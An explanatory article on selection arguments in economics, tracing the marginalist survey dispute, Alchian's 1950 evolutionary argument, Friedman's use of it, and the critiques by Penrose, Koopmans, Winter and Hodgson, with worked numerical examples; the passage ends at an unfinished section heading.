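# Market selection arguments that competition produces rational-looking behavior

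## What is a selection argument for rational behavior?

A selection argument is an inference about how something behaves, based on the fact that it survived a competitive or training process. In the best-known example, from economics, firms that lose money eventually close and firms that earn money can grow, so the firms in business at any moment should mostly act as if they were trying to maximize profit, whatever their owners intended or understood. The strong form of this idea, called the market selection hypothesis, is that markets drive out firms that do not maximize profit and, in financial markets, traders whose beliefs are less accurate. Biologists reason similarly about the traits of organisms, as do some AI researchers about trained neural networks.

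Profit maximization means choosing the most profitable feasible action. A maximizer is any firm, trader or agent whose choices are the best available by a stated measure, whether or not it calculates them. This matters because economists turned to selection when surveys suggested that businessmen did not make such calculations.

### The survey dispute

By the 1930s the standard theory of the firm was marginalist. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, marginal revenue is the extra income from selling it, and a firm earns the most by expanding until the two are equal. For a firm with some control over its price, this gives a formula familiar from Joan Robinson's work on monopoly: (P − MC)/P = 1/e. Here P is the price, MC is the marginal cost, and e is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. If one more unit costs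 $10 to make and e is 3, the best price is $15. Rent and managers' salaries do not affect this price, since the firm pays them however much it sells.

In 1936 a group of Oxford economists began sending questionnaires to businessmen and inviting them to the university to discuss how they ran their firms. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch published results from 38 firms, 33 of them in manufacturing. Most of these firms set prices by what Hall and Hitch called full cost. The firms took the direct cost of a unit, added a percentage for overheads, and then added another for profit, often 10 percent. In a thesis on the practice, Nubbemeyer writes the rule as p = (1 + λ)(c + f), where c is direct cost, f is overhead per unit and λ is the profit margin.

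With a direct cost of $10 per unit, overhead of $3 per unit and a margin of 10 percent, the full-cost price is $14.30, which happens to be close to the marginalist price of $15. If sales halve in a slump and the firm spreads the same overhead over the units it still sells, overhead per unit doubles to $6 and the full-cost price rises to $17.60, while the marginalist price stays at $15 unless the elasticity of demand has changed. Firms could avoid this perverse rise by calculating their costs at a "normal" level of output, and the Oxford firms typically did. Demand played little part in either calculation, and Hall and Hitch concluded that such a rule of thumb could maximize profit only by accident.

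Another challenge came from the American labor market. A minimum wage introduced around 1940 had raised relative labor costs in the southern United States, but employment in some of the affected industries then grew more in the South than in the North. Richard Lester, an economist at Princeton, asked Southern employers how they responded when their relative costs rose, and published the answers in 1946. *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin, 1997) lists the responses from most to least common: raising efficiency, introducing labor-saving devices, increasing sales efforts, changing the product's price or quality, and cutting output and employment. The response one would expect under textbook competition was therefore the least common. The most common response was also hard to reconcile with profit maximization, because a firm that can find new efficiencies once wages rise had presumably been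 forgoing profit before.

Fritz Machlup replied for the marginalists in the same year. He distrusted questionnaires because they reach unrepresentative samples and use words that businessmen and economists understand differently. He also thought that some other marginalist model would fit almost any of the answers. His most durable point was an analogy with driving. A theory of how drivers overtake would have to include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the available acceleration, but a driver behind a truck sizes up the situation and goes without calculating any of these. Machlup (1967) returned to the analogy in *Theories of the Firm* to add a restriction that he thought readers had missed. The theory predicts that fog will slow traffic as a whole, but it makes no firm prediction about any one driver. Price theory can likewise predict how a wage increase will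 move the price of cotton textiles, provided that many firms make them, but it was never meant to predict what a particular corporation will charge.

Drivers who misjudge a situation have accidents or near misses, and learn from them. For the analogy to hold, Machlup's readers still needed a reason to think that a manager's unreasoned judgment would be as good as an experienced driver's.

Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Machlup called it a draw, since marginalism still filled the textbooks while the journals kept publishing alternatives. Mongin thinks that by about 1955 most economists considered it settled in favor of marginalism, largely because of a report in which Richard Heflebower showed that mark-ups rose and fell roughly with demand over the business cycle. Mongin is unimpressed, because Robinson's formula was precise enough to test and Heflebower did not try to test it.

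The finding about pricing itself has held up well. Nubbemeyer reports that more than thirty studies between 1939 and 1960 confirmed that firms price by adding a margin to cost. A 1956 survey of 110 large American firms was among the few results that economists read as favoring marginalism. It found that over 80 percent of the firms tended to vary their margins with the factors that marginal analysis recognizes, but its author had drawn the sample from firms with a reputation for good management. Much better data came from *Average-cost pricing* (Altomonte, Barattieri and Basu, 2015), which surveyed more than 14,000 firms in seven European countries and found that roughly three-quarters of those able to set their own prices did so as a margin over total cost. The share was 72 percent among firms with 10 to 19 employees and 74 percent among those with 250 or more. If the practice slowed firms'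 growth much, one would expect it to be less common among the large ones. The similar shares suggest that the practice does little harm, although they could also appear if competition acted too slowly for the harm to affect firm size.

Roy Harrod offered a different kind of reply, published alongside the Oxford results. He accepted that businessmen often lacked the information to work out the best price, and compared new business procedures to mutations. Procedures might begin by accident and then displace others because they led to better results, in which case "it would not be by accident that they are still used" (quoted in HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*). Harrod therefore thought economists should respect a widely used procedure more than their own analysis would incline them to. Nubbemeyer observes that Harrod left open how such a process would work and under what conditions.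 Armen Alchian gave the idea its classic statement in 1950, and Milton Friedman used it in 1953 to defend the assumption of profit maximization.

### What a selection process needs

Biologists have stated the conditions more exactly than Harrod did. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced natural selection to three principles: individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential success), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect, so what succeeded in one generation is still there in the next. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin stressed that the mechanism of inheritance does not matter, and that cultural transmission would do as well as genes. For firms and machines, the third condition can therefore be stated more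 loosely as persistence or copying.

One of his examples is a very simple case of selection. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues placed RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it and the building blocks for new molecules. Copying errors supplied the variation. One mutant was resistant to a chemical that interferes with copying. When the chemical was present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Each copy inherited the resistance, so the mutant's share grew. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage.

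In a market, firms might differ in their pricing rules. One manufacturer adds 5 percent to full cost, another 10 and another 20, perhaps only because the founder did. These rules produce different profits. A firm with higher profits can expand, and its rivals may imitate it. This process works only if firms keep their rules over time. If each firm picked a new margin at random every January, the firms that had profited last year would no longer be using the margins that earned those profits, and the more profitable margins would not spread.

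Engineers sometimes run a selection process deliberately in machine learning. An engineer trains twenty neural networks with different settings and scores each on examples not used in training. She discards the ten with the lowest scores and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. After several rounds, the surviving settings score far better than the ones she began with, and she may not know why. Gradient training, the usual way of training a single network, fits the three conditions less closely because it adjusts that network in small steps instead of selecting among several networks.

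Selection can work through differences in growth alone, without anyone dying. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Neither takes anything from the other, but if one divides faster, its share of the total keeps rising. In the same way, if one of two firms in a growing market grows faster, its share of the market rises.

### Four conclusions that people draw

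Suppose that a market meets all three conditions and has been running for some time. There are at least four things that one might conclude about it, and discussions of selection often slide from one to another:

(a) Survivors did better than the firms that failed.

(b) Survivors' behavior is close to the best available.

(c) The market as a whole ends where a market of maximizers would.

(d) Survivors contain machinery that maximizes.

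Conclusion (a) requires only that firms fail more because of poor performance than because of bad luck. It is relative to the firms that happened to be competing, so if every bakery in a town wastes flour, the one that wastes the least may prosper for decades.

Getting from (a) to (b) requires that somebody tried the good options and that the process had time to sort them from the worse ones. Lester's employers, for example, had outlasted their competitors, so (a) may well have been true of them. But if they could find new efficiencies as soon as wages rose, they had not been doing the best they could.

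Conclusion (c) extends to prices, total output and the number of firms. HET Website summarizes Israel Kirzner's 1962 objection that prices result from what firms do, so they cannot serve as a fixed standard by which the market eliminates firms. A firm can respond optimally to the prices it faces while other firms' mistakes keep those prices at the wrong level. Machlup's defense of marginal analysis required less than (c). He needed prices and quantities to move in the predicted direction after a change in wages or taxes, but he did not claim to predict the levels at which they would settle.

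Conclusion (d) concerns what goes on inside the firm. An optimizer is a system that internally searches over options and picks those that score well on some objective, so the term is narrower than "maximizer". Machlup's driver may overtake at exactly the right moment without being an optimizer, and full-cost pricing could be a business example. Altomonte and colleagues model a firm that maximizes profit while keeping its risk of bankruptcy below a set threshold. The firm's best price is a mark-up on marginal cost when the threshold does not bind, and average cost when it does. A manager who got the full-cost formula from his accountant could therefore charge the right price without ever having solved the firm's maximization problem. The model shows that this is possible, but not whether the firms in the survey face that problem.

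Conclusion (b) therefore needs more support than (a), and (c) and (d) each need more than (b), though (c) and (d) are independent of each other. An industry of pure rule-followers could reach the same prices and output as an industry of maximizers if selection had left the right rules in the right proportions. In another industry, every firm might have a planning department that searches diligently for the most profitable price, but with all of them using the same mistaken cost figures, the market would reach different prices and output.

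The planning departments also show that a firm can have a process for maximizing and still perform poorly, so this ranking reflects how much one has to establish. Someone who argues from survival, though, has only performance as evidence. They must first show that it is close to the best available, and then that a search inside the firm explains it better than a lucky or inherited rule does.

### How long selection takes

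Selection arguments can require a lot of time, which is easy to overlook. If two firms start at the same size, reinvest everything they earn, and grow at 10 percent and 8 percent a year, the ratio of their sizes after t years is (1.10/1.08)^t. The faster-growing firm gains about 1.85 percent on its rival each year, so it takes about 38 years to become twice as large. After a century it is a little over six times as large and has about 86 percent of their joint total. It needs about 250 years to reach 99 percent.

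After a hundred years, the slower firm has grown to about 2,200 times its original size and still has a seventh of the joint total. Nobody looking at its accounts would think it was being eliminated. An observer who sampled the market then would find (a) hard to apply, since no firm has failed, and would be wrong to infer from the slower firm's long survival that its methods were the best available.

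With Spiegelman's RNA, by comparison, the ratio of the resistant mutant to the original type doubled about every four minutes in the presence of the chemical. If the two types started in equal amounts and had enough raw material, after an hour of growth at those rates the mutant would outnumber the original by more than 40,000 to one.

Assuming equal starting sizes also favors the better firm, because a new method usually begins with one newcomer. If that newcomer starts with 1 percent of the joint total and keeps its two-point growth advantage throughout, it will take about 250 years to draw level. Imitation could shorten the wait considerably if the slower firm can work out which of its rival's habits cause the extra growth.

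## What did Alchian argue in 1950, and how was it received?

Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that both sides of the survey dispute had missed the point by arguing over whether businessmen think in terms of marginal analysis. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he tried to show that economists could use marginal analysis regardless of how businessmen thought. He began with a model in which firms act entirely at random, and later gave them foresight and the ability to learn.

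### Why "maximize profit" gives no instruction

Alchian took his opening argument from the economist Gerhard Tintner. When the future is uncertain, each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads of different actions overlap. Suppose a bakery can either open a second shop, which is equally likely to earn $300,000 or lose $100,000, or extend its opening hours, which is equally likely to earn $60,000 or $80,000. The second shop has the higher average ($100,000 against $70,000) and the wider spread. Alchian thought it made no sense to ask which of two such actions maximizes profit. The owner may prefer one spread to the other, but her preference depends on how she feels about risk, not just on wanting to maximize profit.

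Alchian argued that choosing the option with the higher average outcome ignores the spread of possible outcomes, which is what makes the choice difficult. His argument is convincing for a family that could lose its only bakery, but less so for a large company that makes hundreds of small, unrelated bets, because its gains and losses will mostly average out.

Alchian did accept that "maximum profits" can describe a result. At the end of the year, one of the bakery's options will have been more profitable, but the owner could not have used that fact to choose between them.

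### Predictions about a population

Alchian replaced maximization with a test based on realized profits. Firms that make positive profits stay in business and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to the result. A firm has to do better than its actual competitors, but it need not come near the best possible performance. As in a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

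Since only results count, a firm can also survive by being lucky. Alchian expected that the more uncertain the world was, the more often profits would go to the venturesome instead of the careful. In a hypothetical market, 1,000 careful firms each earn $50,000, while 1,000 bold firms each have a one-in-ten chance of earning $300,000 and otherwise lose $50,000. The bold strategy loses $15,000 on average, but about 100 of the bold firms will win and become the most profitable in the market. Anyone who studied these winners for advice would learn a strategy that usually fails.

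An economist can still make predictions about such a world. In Alchian's example, thousands of travelers set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has gas stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict that all the travelers still moving after a while will be on it, but can't predict where any one traveler will go. An onlooker might call these travelers wise, although they were only lucky. If the gasoline supplies then move to a different road, some of the travelers stranded there can drive on, so the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed route.

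Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose the surveys were right and no employer adjusts the workforce when wages rise. To put numbers on his example, take 100 firms with the same output, half using 10 workers and 4 machines and half using 6 workers and 8 machines. If a worker and a machine each cost $100 a day, every firm spends $1,400 a day. When the daily wage rises to $120, the firms with more workers spend $1,600 and the firms with more machines spend $1,520. If 20 of the higher-cost firms then close, the industry falls from 1.33 workers per machine to 1.15. Marginal analysis predicts a shift in this direction, but here it happens without any firm replacing workers with machines.

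Alchian concluded that the kind of questionnaires economists had used could not show whether the analysis was valid. An employer may truthfully answer that he would change nothing, and the industry's average will still change. This reasoning addresses what Lester's employers said, but not the faster growth of Southern employment after the minimum wage. Employment figures describe whole populations of firms, which is where Alchian argued the effect should appear.

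### Luck and long-lived firms

Alchian warned against crediting the owners of long-lived firms with skill, because some firms could last for generations by luck. He used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the loser of the first toss draws level. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players passed the game on to their heirs.

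Alchian's figures are somewhat high, though correcting them doesn't affect his point. With a fair coin, the chance that a pair has not yet drawn level after 2n tosses is about 1/√(πn). Ten years of daily tossing is about 105 million tosses, so n is about 52.6 million and the chance is about 1 in 12,900. About 78 of the million pairs should remain. After a thousand years, n is a hundred times larger, so the number of pairs is ten times smaller, about eight.

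The formula also shows how luck can look like experience. Half of the pairs stop at the second toss, and fewer than 5,000 remain after the first day. Among pairs still playing after ten years, the leader is ahead by about 13,000 on average, so the other player is unlikely to catch up soon. Fewer than 5 percent of these pairs will stop in the eleventh year. Someone who saw only how rarely the old pairs stopped might conclude that the leaders had learned to play well.

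Alchian thought that one could infer nothing from a business's hundred years of operation without knowing how many businesses had started out and the size, risk and frequency of the bets they made. He added that there might be fewer old firms than luck would produce. The coin game shows only that old age by itself is weak evidence of skill. It does not show that real firms survive by luck, because its players have no skill that could make a difference. The case for skill would be stronger if more firms had lasted than chance would leave, or if the survivors shared a practice that the failures had lacked.

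### Imitation and the nearsighted grasshopper

After showing what chance alone could do, Alchian considered people who try to make money, which they do mostly by copying. When managers cannot tell which action is best, they adopt whatever successful firms have in common. He suggested that conventional mark-ups, accounting ratios and advertising policies had all begun as copies of what successful firms did. Following convention also protects managers, because a manager who breaks with it and fails has no excuse.

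Copying is often inaccurate, and a manager who copies badly may stumble on something better, which others then copy. Alchian therefore compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Some innovators know what they are doing, but his account does not require them to.

This plausibly explains how full-cost pricing arose, but the practice does not ensure that a firm survives. A manager can set a price 10 percent above unit cost, but he cannot make customers buy enough units at that price to cover his costs. Alchian compared this to trying to control a car's speed by setting the speedometer needle by hand.

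Managers can also learn by trial and error, which economists had presumed would eventually lead them to maximum profit. Alchian thought this would work only if managers could tell whether a trial had succeeded and if there were a path to the maximum along which profit rose at every step. He illustrated the need for such a path with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to climb down or hop to another rock. Likewise, a firm might already make the best possible version of its current product, but eventually earn far more from a different product that would lose money for the first two years.

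In a changing environment, trial and error becomes an unreliable way to find even a local optimum. If a bakery raises its prices in the month its main rival closes, the owner cannot tell from higher profits whether the new prices were a good idea. She can observe only whether the result was tolerable. Alchian admitted that he could not prove how often real firms meet the two conditions for trial and error to reach the best outcome, but he considered the available evidence, which he did not specify, "overwhelmingly unfavorable".

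### From positive profits to maximum profits

Many economists remember Alchian for a stronger claim than the one he made. In a biography for Econlib, David Henderson credits him with the view that the companies that survive will be those that came close to maximizing profits, by luck or by design, so the companies we observe will have maximized profits. One passage in the paper gives this reading some support, where Alchian wrote that survival conditions may push firms toward an optimum that nobody can know in advance. But near the end he warned that "the economist may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms' responses to change will converge on what they would have done with perfect foresight. He wrote that success comes from among the actions firms have actually tried.

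Levallois (2008) reports in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, a history of Alchian's paper, that Stephen Enke, a colleague at UCLA, had persuaded a reluctant Alchian to write up what Alchian considered an obvious classroom remark. Enke was more willing than Alchian to draw a strong conclusion from it. In a 1951 article, he argued that where firms compete actively, and are not isolated monopolies, natural selection will in the long run tend to spare only those that have almost or completely optimized. Economists could then predict an industry's behavior as if every firm knew how to maximize its profits.

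Competition could make the test of positive profits more demanding by lowering the price. Suppose three groups of firms make the same product for $10, $11 and $12, and it sells for $12.50. All of them earn a profit. If the $10 firms expand until the price falls to $10.50, the others will lose money on each sale and must improve or close. The survivors then have the lowest costs in the industry. But if an $8 method exists that nobody has tried, the $10 firms can survive indefinitely, because the price won't be driven below their costs. Alchian dismissed the idea that perfect competition makes positive and maximum profits equivalent, calling it "a very implausible assumption".

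Milton Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's paper for the *Journal of Political Economy*, gave the stronger version its best-known form in his 1953 essay on the methodology of economics. He wrote that the immediate cause of a firm's behavior could be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". Whenever the firm happens to behave as a rational and informed maximizer would, it will prosper and gain resources to expand. Otherwise it will tend to lose resources and will need outside money to stay in business. Friedman concluded that natural selection helps to validate the hypothesis that firms maximize their returns.

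HET Website accuses Friedman of confusing the profits that firms intend to make with those they realize. That seems unfair, since he explicitly allowed for firms that behave correctly by chance. He differs from Alchian in the standard that firms have to meet. A firm that earns $80,000 when it could have earned $100,000 is not maximizing, but it is not losing resources either. Friedman's conclusion follows only if competition is strong enough to turn the $80,000 into a loss, which is roughly Enke's condition, and Friedman's passage does not mention it. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal's special issue, likewise describes Alchian's formulation as much milder than Friedman's because it implies only relative superiority.

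Friedman also accepted Alchian's point, in a footnote, that uncertainty prevents anyone from deliberately maximizing profits in advance. He said that firms behave as if they maximized expected returns, a term he left broad enough to cover several ways of ranking risky prospects. But a firm's survival depends on its actual returns. In the example of the 2,000 firms, the careful strategy has the higher expected return, but the firms with the largest actual returns all used the bold one.

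Friedman also supported the hypothesis with the long record of economists using it without seeing its predictions fail. He gave this record more weight than selection, though he conceded that it was extremely hard to document. Tjalling Koopmans and Sidney Winter later challenged the selection passage, but Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, observes that Winter's critique is less well known than Friedman's essay.

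Scholars still draw strong conclusions from Alchian's paper. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, use it against behavioral economists, who study systematic errors in people's decisions. They suggest that the apparent defects of profitable firms, such as conservatism and excessive bureaucracy, may hold employees' biases in check, and that the persistence of these defects is strong evidence that they do. The first suggestion is reasonable, and one could test it, for instance by comparing the errors of bureaucratic firms with those of looser ones. But Alchian's argument doesn't support the inference from persistence, because cumbersome committees that every bank has could persist whether they help or not.

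### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, attacked Alchian's argument in 1952. He had relied on competition to separate good firms from bad ones while claiming that the firms' motives did not matter. Penrose asked where the competition would come from if businessmen were not seeking profits. Alchian answered in 1953 that she had confused intended profits with realized ones. Firms that realize profits can continue to operate even if they were not seeking them.

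Suppose the owner of a town's most profitable bakery is content with his income, so he neither expands nor cuts his prices. The other bakers do not copy his methods because they are not seeking profit either. A bakery that cannot cover its costs will still close, as Alchian's reply implies, but the rest can keep using inferior methods, and the best methods will not spread. Alchian's reply therefore explains why loss-making firms disappear, but Penrose was right that the growth of successful firms needs a further explanation. In the fuller version of his model, Alchian partly explained this growth by assuming that people copy success in pursuit of profit. Penrose's objection is strongest against the version in which firms act at random.

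Penrose also objected to the biology. She accepted that an analogy could enliven a dull explanation, but thought that Alchian was using his as the explanation itself, which required firms and organisms to be alike in the relevant respects. She thought they were not, because human decisions and motives are central to what firms do. She also worried that talk of natural selection would make the growth of big business seem natural and even inevitable, and so distract from questions of ethics and public policy. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, connects this worry with her political experience. Senator Joseph McCarthy accused her colleague and friend Owen Lattimore of being a Soviet agent in 1950, and she became secretary of Lattimore's defense fund in 1953. Levallois acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that politics dictated her criticism. Later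 in life, Penrose spoke approvingly of evolutionary thinking in economics.

### A statistical argument

Alchian responded that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy", which he had added because readers of an early draft thought it would help. Penrose pointed out that Alchian's paper had claimed to embody the principles of biological evolution. Decades later, Alchian told a conference that he had simply applied well-known evolutionary theory to a dispute between two people arguing about something irrelevant.

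Levallois finds that the argument originated in statistics. Alchian studied at Stanford in 1938 under W. Allen Wallis, who taught the methods of Ronald Fisher, a founder of both modern statistics and the mathematical theory of natural selection. After the war, Wallis recommended Alchian to the RAND Corporation, a research organization created to serve the US Air Force. Charles Hitch, whose Oxford survey had helped start the dispute over pricing, directed its economics division.

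At RAND, Alchian studied the production of 22 types of wartime aircraft. Manufacturers predicted their labor costs from a curve on which each additional plane took less work than the one before. He found that for a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions were off by 25 percent on average. With errors that large, no one can say with confidence which of two aircraft programs is cheaper if their estimated costs differ by only 10 percent. His 1950 paper begins with the same problem, that the possible outcomes of different choices overlap.

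Levallois also points to a RAND study of bombing systems that went badly wrong because the analysts had no agreed measure of success. They could compare systems by cost, by the weight of aircraft lost or by the number of crews lost, each relative to the damage inflicted, and former airmen were appalled at how little lives counted. This study is a less likely influence than the aircraft work, because RAND presented it to the Air Force in January 1950 and Alchian was already discussing a revised version of his paper with Friedman in November 1949. The wider debate at RAND over how to choose measures of success may still have affected him.

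In the November letter, Alchian described his paper as an attempt to bring into economics the methods of both evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behavior of a gas from the random motion of its molecules. He made the same comparison in the published paper, noting that physicists can predict what large numbers of atoms will do even though atoms do not know the laws of nature. Levallois thinks this combination of methods explains why the paper appealed both to defenders of maximization and to economists who wanted an evolutionary alternative.

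He also reads Alchian as saying that an industry will end up with only maximizing firms, by analogy with Fisher's theory, in which the fittest type spreads until no variation in fitness remains. But the analogy supports a weaker conclusion, because the type that spreads is only the fittest of those present and may not maximize.

The comparison with a gas is also limited by the small number of firms. A cubic centimeter of air contains more than ten billion billion molecules, so their individual movements cancel out almost perfectly, but an industry may contain only a dozen firms. If only two firms had faced the wage increase in Alchian's example, one with more workers and one with more machines, a lucky order could have saved the first while the second closed, and the industry would have moved in the opposite direction to his prediction.

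## What did Koopmans and Winter say was missing from the argument?

Neither Alchian nor Friedman wrote down a full model of the selection process he relied on. Tjalling Koopmans, an economist at Yale, objected to this gap in 1957. If economists believe in profit maximization because competition punishes firms that depart from it, he wrote, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization" that it implies in certain circumstances. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley quote the passage and later formally test his concern.

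Koopmans objected that Friedman used selection only to justify assuming that firms maximize, and then built the theory on that assumption alone. He did not deny that selection happens or that it can produce maximizing behavior, but he wanted the selection process itself in the theory, so that economists would derive maximization where it follows and do without it elsewhere. Such a theory has to state which decision rules firms start with, how much firms using each rule earn at given prices, how earnings change a firm's size, and how the firms' combined output changes prices. A decision rule maps the conditions a firm faces to what it does. An economist can then work out, year by year, whether the maximizing firms displace the others.

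An assumption of maximization applies equally to a bakery on a crowded street, a subsidized shipyard and the only hospital in a county. If maximization instead results from selection, we should expect it mainly at the bakery, because the shipyard and the hospital can perform badly for decades without closing. We should also expect more mistakes in a new industry than in an old one.

### Winter's model

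Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a Yale dissertation that he began around 1959 and published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). In the model, as Tokumaru describes it in *Innovation and Organization*, each firm has its own rule for setting output and price, and some of these rules maximize profit. Profitable firms reinvest and grow, firms that lose money shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry settles into what Winter called a selection equilibrium, where every remaining firm breaks even.

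Rules that do not maximize profit can survive in this equilibrium. Suppose that making q units costs 100 + q² dollars. A maximizer that takes the price p as given will make p/2 units, because at that point one more unit costs as much as it sells for. Another firm makes 10 units whatever the price. At a price of $20, both firms make 10 units, spend $200 and take in $200, so neither grows at the other's expense. Selection at $20 therefore does not distinguish between their rules, even though the firms would make different amounts at any other price.

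Friedman could accept this result, since both survivors act like maximizers at the prevailing price. But the industry has to reach the equilibrium first. Winter later wrote in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that his models had shown Friedman's conclusion to be sensitive to assumptions on several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned. His critique, continued in papers of 1971 and 1975, amounts to five conditions.

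### Condition 1: some firms already maximize

Selection cannot spread a practice that nobody uses. Suppose every taxi company in a city sends its cars back to the depot after each fare. Competition may favor the companies with the most central depots, but it won't lead to cars waiting where they dropped off their last passengers unless some company tries this.

Successful firms may have little reason to experiment. Winter's 1971 paper, *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, uses Herbert Simon's term "satisficing," which means settling for an option that is good enough. If every firm satisfices and is content with its profits, the search for better rules stops, so some firms have to keep looking.

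A good practice also has to belong to a firm that does well overall. Tokumaru quotes Winter's later observation that an excellent solution to one problem can cover the cost of blunders elsewhere in the firm. If a supermarket chain saves 6 percent of sales through better warehouses and loses 2 percent through bad pricing, it will still beat a rival with ordinary warehouses and perfect pricing. The bad pricing then spreads along with the better warehouses. The market is certain to select the best possible firm only if a single firm has the best combination of practices. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow more than a million combinations, and an industry of 50 firms can try at most 50 of them at a time.

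### Condition 2: behavior lasts long enough to be tested

Like Penrose, Winter thought random behavior was a poor basis for a selection argument. He wrote in 1975 that without a causal link between the characteristics of one generation and the next, "there could be no natural selection and no evolution". He found this link in firms' rules. A firm that sets its price by adding 20 percent to its average cost changes the price whenever its costs change, but keeps the same rule. He and Richard Nelson later developed this idea into their theory of routines.

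Suppose a talented sales director sets a firm's prices, and her methods let it grow at 10 percent a year while a rival of the same initial size grows at 8 percent. When she retires after four years, the firm is less than 8 percent larger than the rival. If her successor uses worse methods, those methods will apply to a larger share of the market because of the growth she achieved.

Keeping a rule for a long time isn't enough for selection to reliably favor better rules if a firm's luck lasts just as long. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance depends on skill and chance. When good or bad luck tends to continue from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, outstanding results come increasingly from luck, and selection can end up disfavoring the most skilled firms.

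### Condition 3: profit turns into growth

Blume and Easley distinguish two ways profits can help a firm expand, either of which can fail. The firm can reinvest the profits it retains, or its profits can attract money from outside investors.

Suppose a family firm earns 15 percent a year on its capital but pays four-fifths of this to the family, so it grows at 3 percent. A rival earns 8 percent but keeps three-quarters of it and grows at 6 percent. If they start at the same size, the less profitable firm will be twice as large as the other after about 25 years. Outside investors could reverse this by funding the more profitable firm, but only if they recognize its advantage and the family wants their money.

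The family firm does acquire the resources for expansion that Friedman mentioned, but it spends them on something else.

### Condition 4: new firms do not keep bringing back poor rules

Tokumaru reports Winter's point that an inferior type of firm can dominate an industry if enough such firms enter it. In a hypothetical city, 100 restaurants open every year, 90 of them badly run and 10 well run. Each year 20 percent of the badly run restaurants and 5 percent of the well-run ones close, and nobody changes how a restaurant is run. The numbers eventually settle at 450 badly run restaurants and 200 well-run ones. Badly run restaurants then make up 69 percent of the total, even though they close at four times the rate of well-run ones.

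Entry can also help selection, because newcomers with cheaper methods put pressure on older firms. It does harm in the restaurant example because newcomers learn nothing from the restaurants that lasted. If most of them copied the well-run restaurants, the same amount of entry would do much less harm. Fewer than 69 percent of customers could also be badly served if well-run restaurants grew larger than the others.

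### Condition 5: conditions change slowly compared with selection

Suppose one shipping company grows at 10 percent in years when fuel is expensive and 6 percent when it is cheap, while a second company does the reverse. A third grows at 8.5 percent every year. If the two kinds of year alternate, the first two companies average just under 8 percent and the third gradually overtakes them, although one of them grows faster than it does in any given year.

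Ulrich Witt found a similar effect in a 1986 simulation, which Tokumaru summarizes. Firms that maximized profit earned the most but were less likely to survive than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximizers operated so close to the ideal scale that they had little margin when demand changed unexpectedly.

Some change can help selection. In Winter's equilibrium, a new price would put the firm that always makes 10 units at a disadvantage, but the price would have to last long enough to drive that firm out. Winter doubted that one could count on this.

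Firms can also change the conditions by growing. If a few companies make fuel from waste cooking oil that restaurants give away, they will prosper and expand until restaurants start charging for the oil. Their method may then no longer be the cheapest. Penrose had warned in 1952 that predicting the survivors would require knowing all such reactions, and that economists knew very little about them.

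Selection can be slow even when nothing outside the industry changes. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models of competition that Carroll and Harrison calibrated to evidence from real populations of organizations. The models took a very long time to approach a steady state. In many cases, stronger strategies failed to displace weaker ones that had become established early.

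### Hodgson's reassessment and later biology

In 1994, Hodgson took up Winter's critique and kept its central project of identifying when selection would favor maximizers. He critically examined Winter's conditions in light of newer evolutionary theory. He also extended the critique by asking what "maximizing" means in an evolutionary setting, a question he argued has no obvious or simple answer.

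Among the shipping companies, the first has the best policy when fuel is expensive, but the third grows fastest over the whole cycle. Someone could call the third company the true maximizer, and could say that a real maximizer in Witt's simulation would have kept more spare margin. Both replies are reasonable if they use a measure and time period specified in advance. If someone chooses the measure and period after seeing who survived, "selection favors maximizers" becomes true by definition and predicts nothing.

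Biologists have also learned more about the variation that selection acts on. Schwesinger (2013), in *Natural and Economic Selection*, draws on evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in the growth of embryos produce new kinds of organisms. Very different species share much of their genetic machinery. For example, the structural protein actin has 91 percent of the same amino acid sequence in yeast and humans. Much of animal evolution has consisted of rearranging shared networks of regulatory genes, and no fundamentally new body plan has appeared since the Cambrian period, which ended more than 480 million years ago. Selection therefore acts on a limited range of variants, which depends on the lineage's history.

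This supports Winter's first condition, because the best design may never have arisen for selection to favor. Schwesinger applies the point to Friedman by noting that people inherit a sense of fairness and limited powers of calculation, so there may never be a perfectly rational and selfish manager for competition among businesses to select. The limits on how firms are organized are probably looser than those on organisms, because a bank can copy a supermarket's way of managing queues but a mammal cannot copy an insect's wings. Schwesinger himself says that almost all observable human adaptation today is cultural.

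In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized biologists for assuming that every trait must have an adaptive explanation. An article in Evonomics argues that this criticism also applies to Friedman's defense of economic theory. This is a fair criticism of his passage on selection, but he gave more weight to the theory's record of predictions.

### Are approximate predictions enough?

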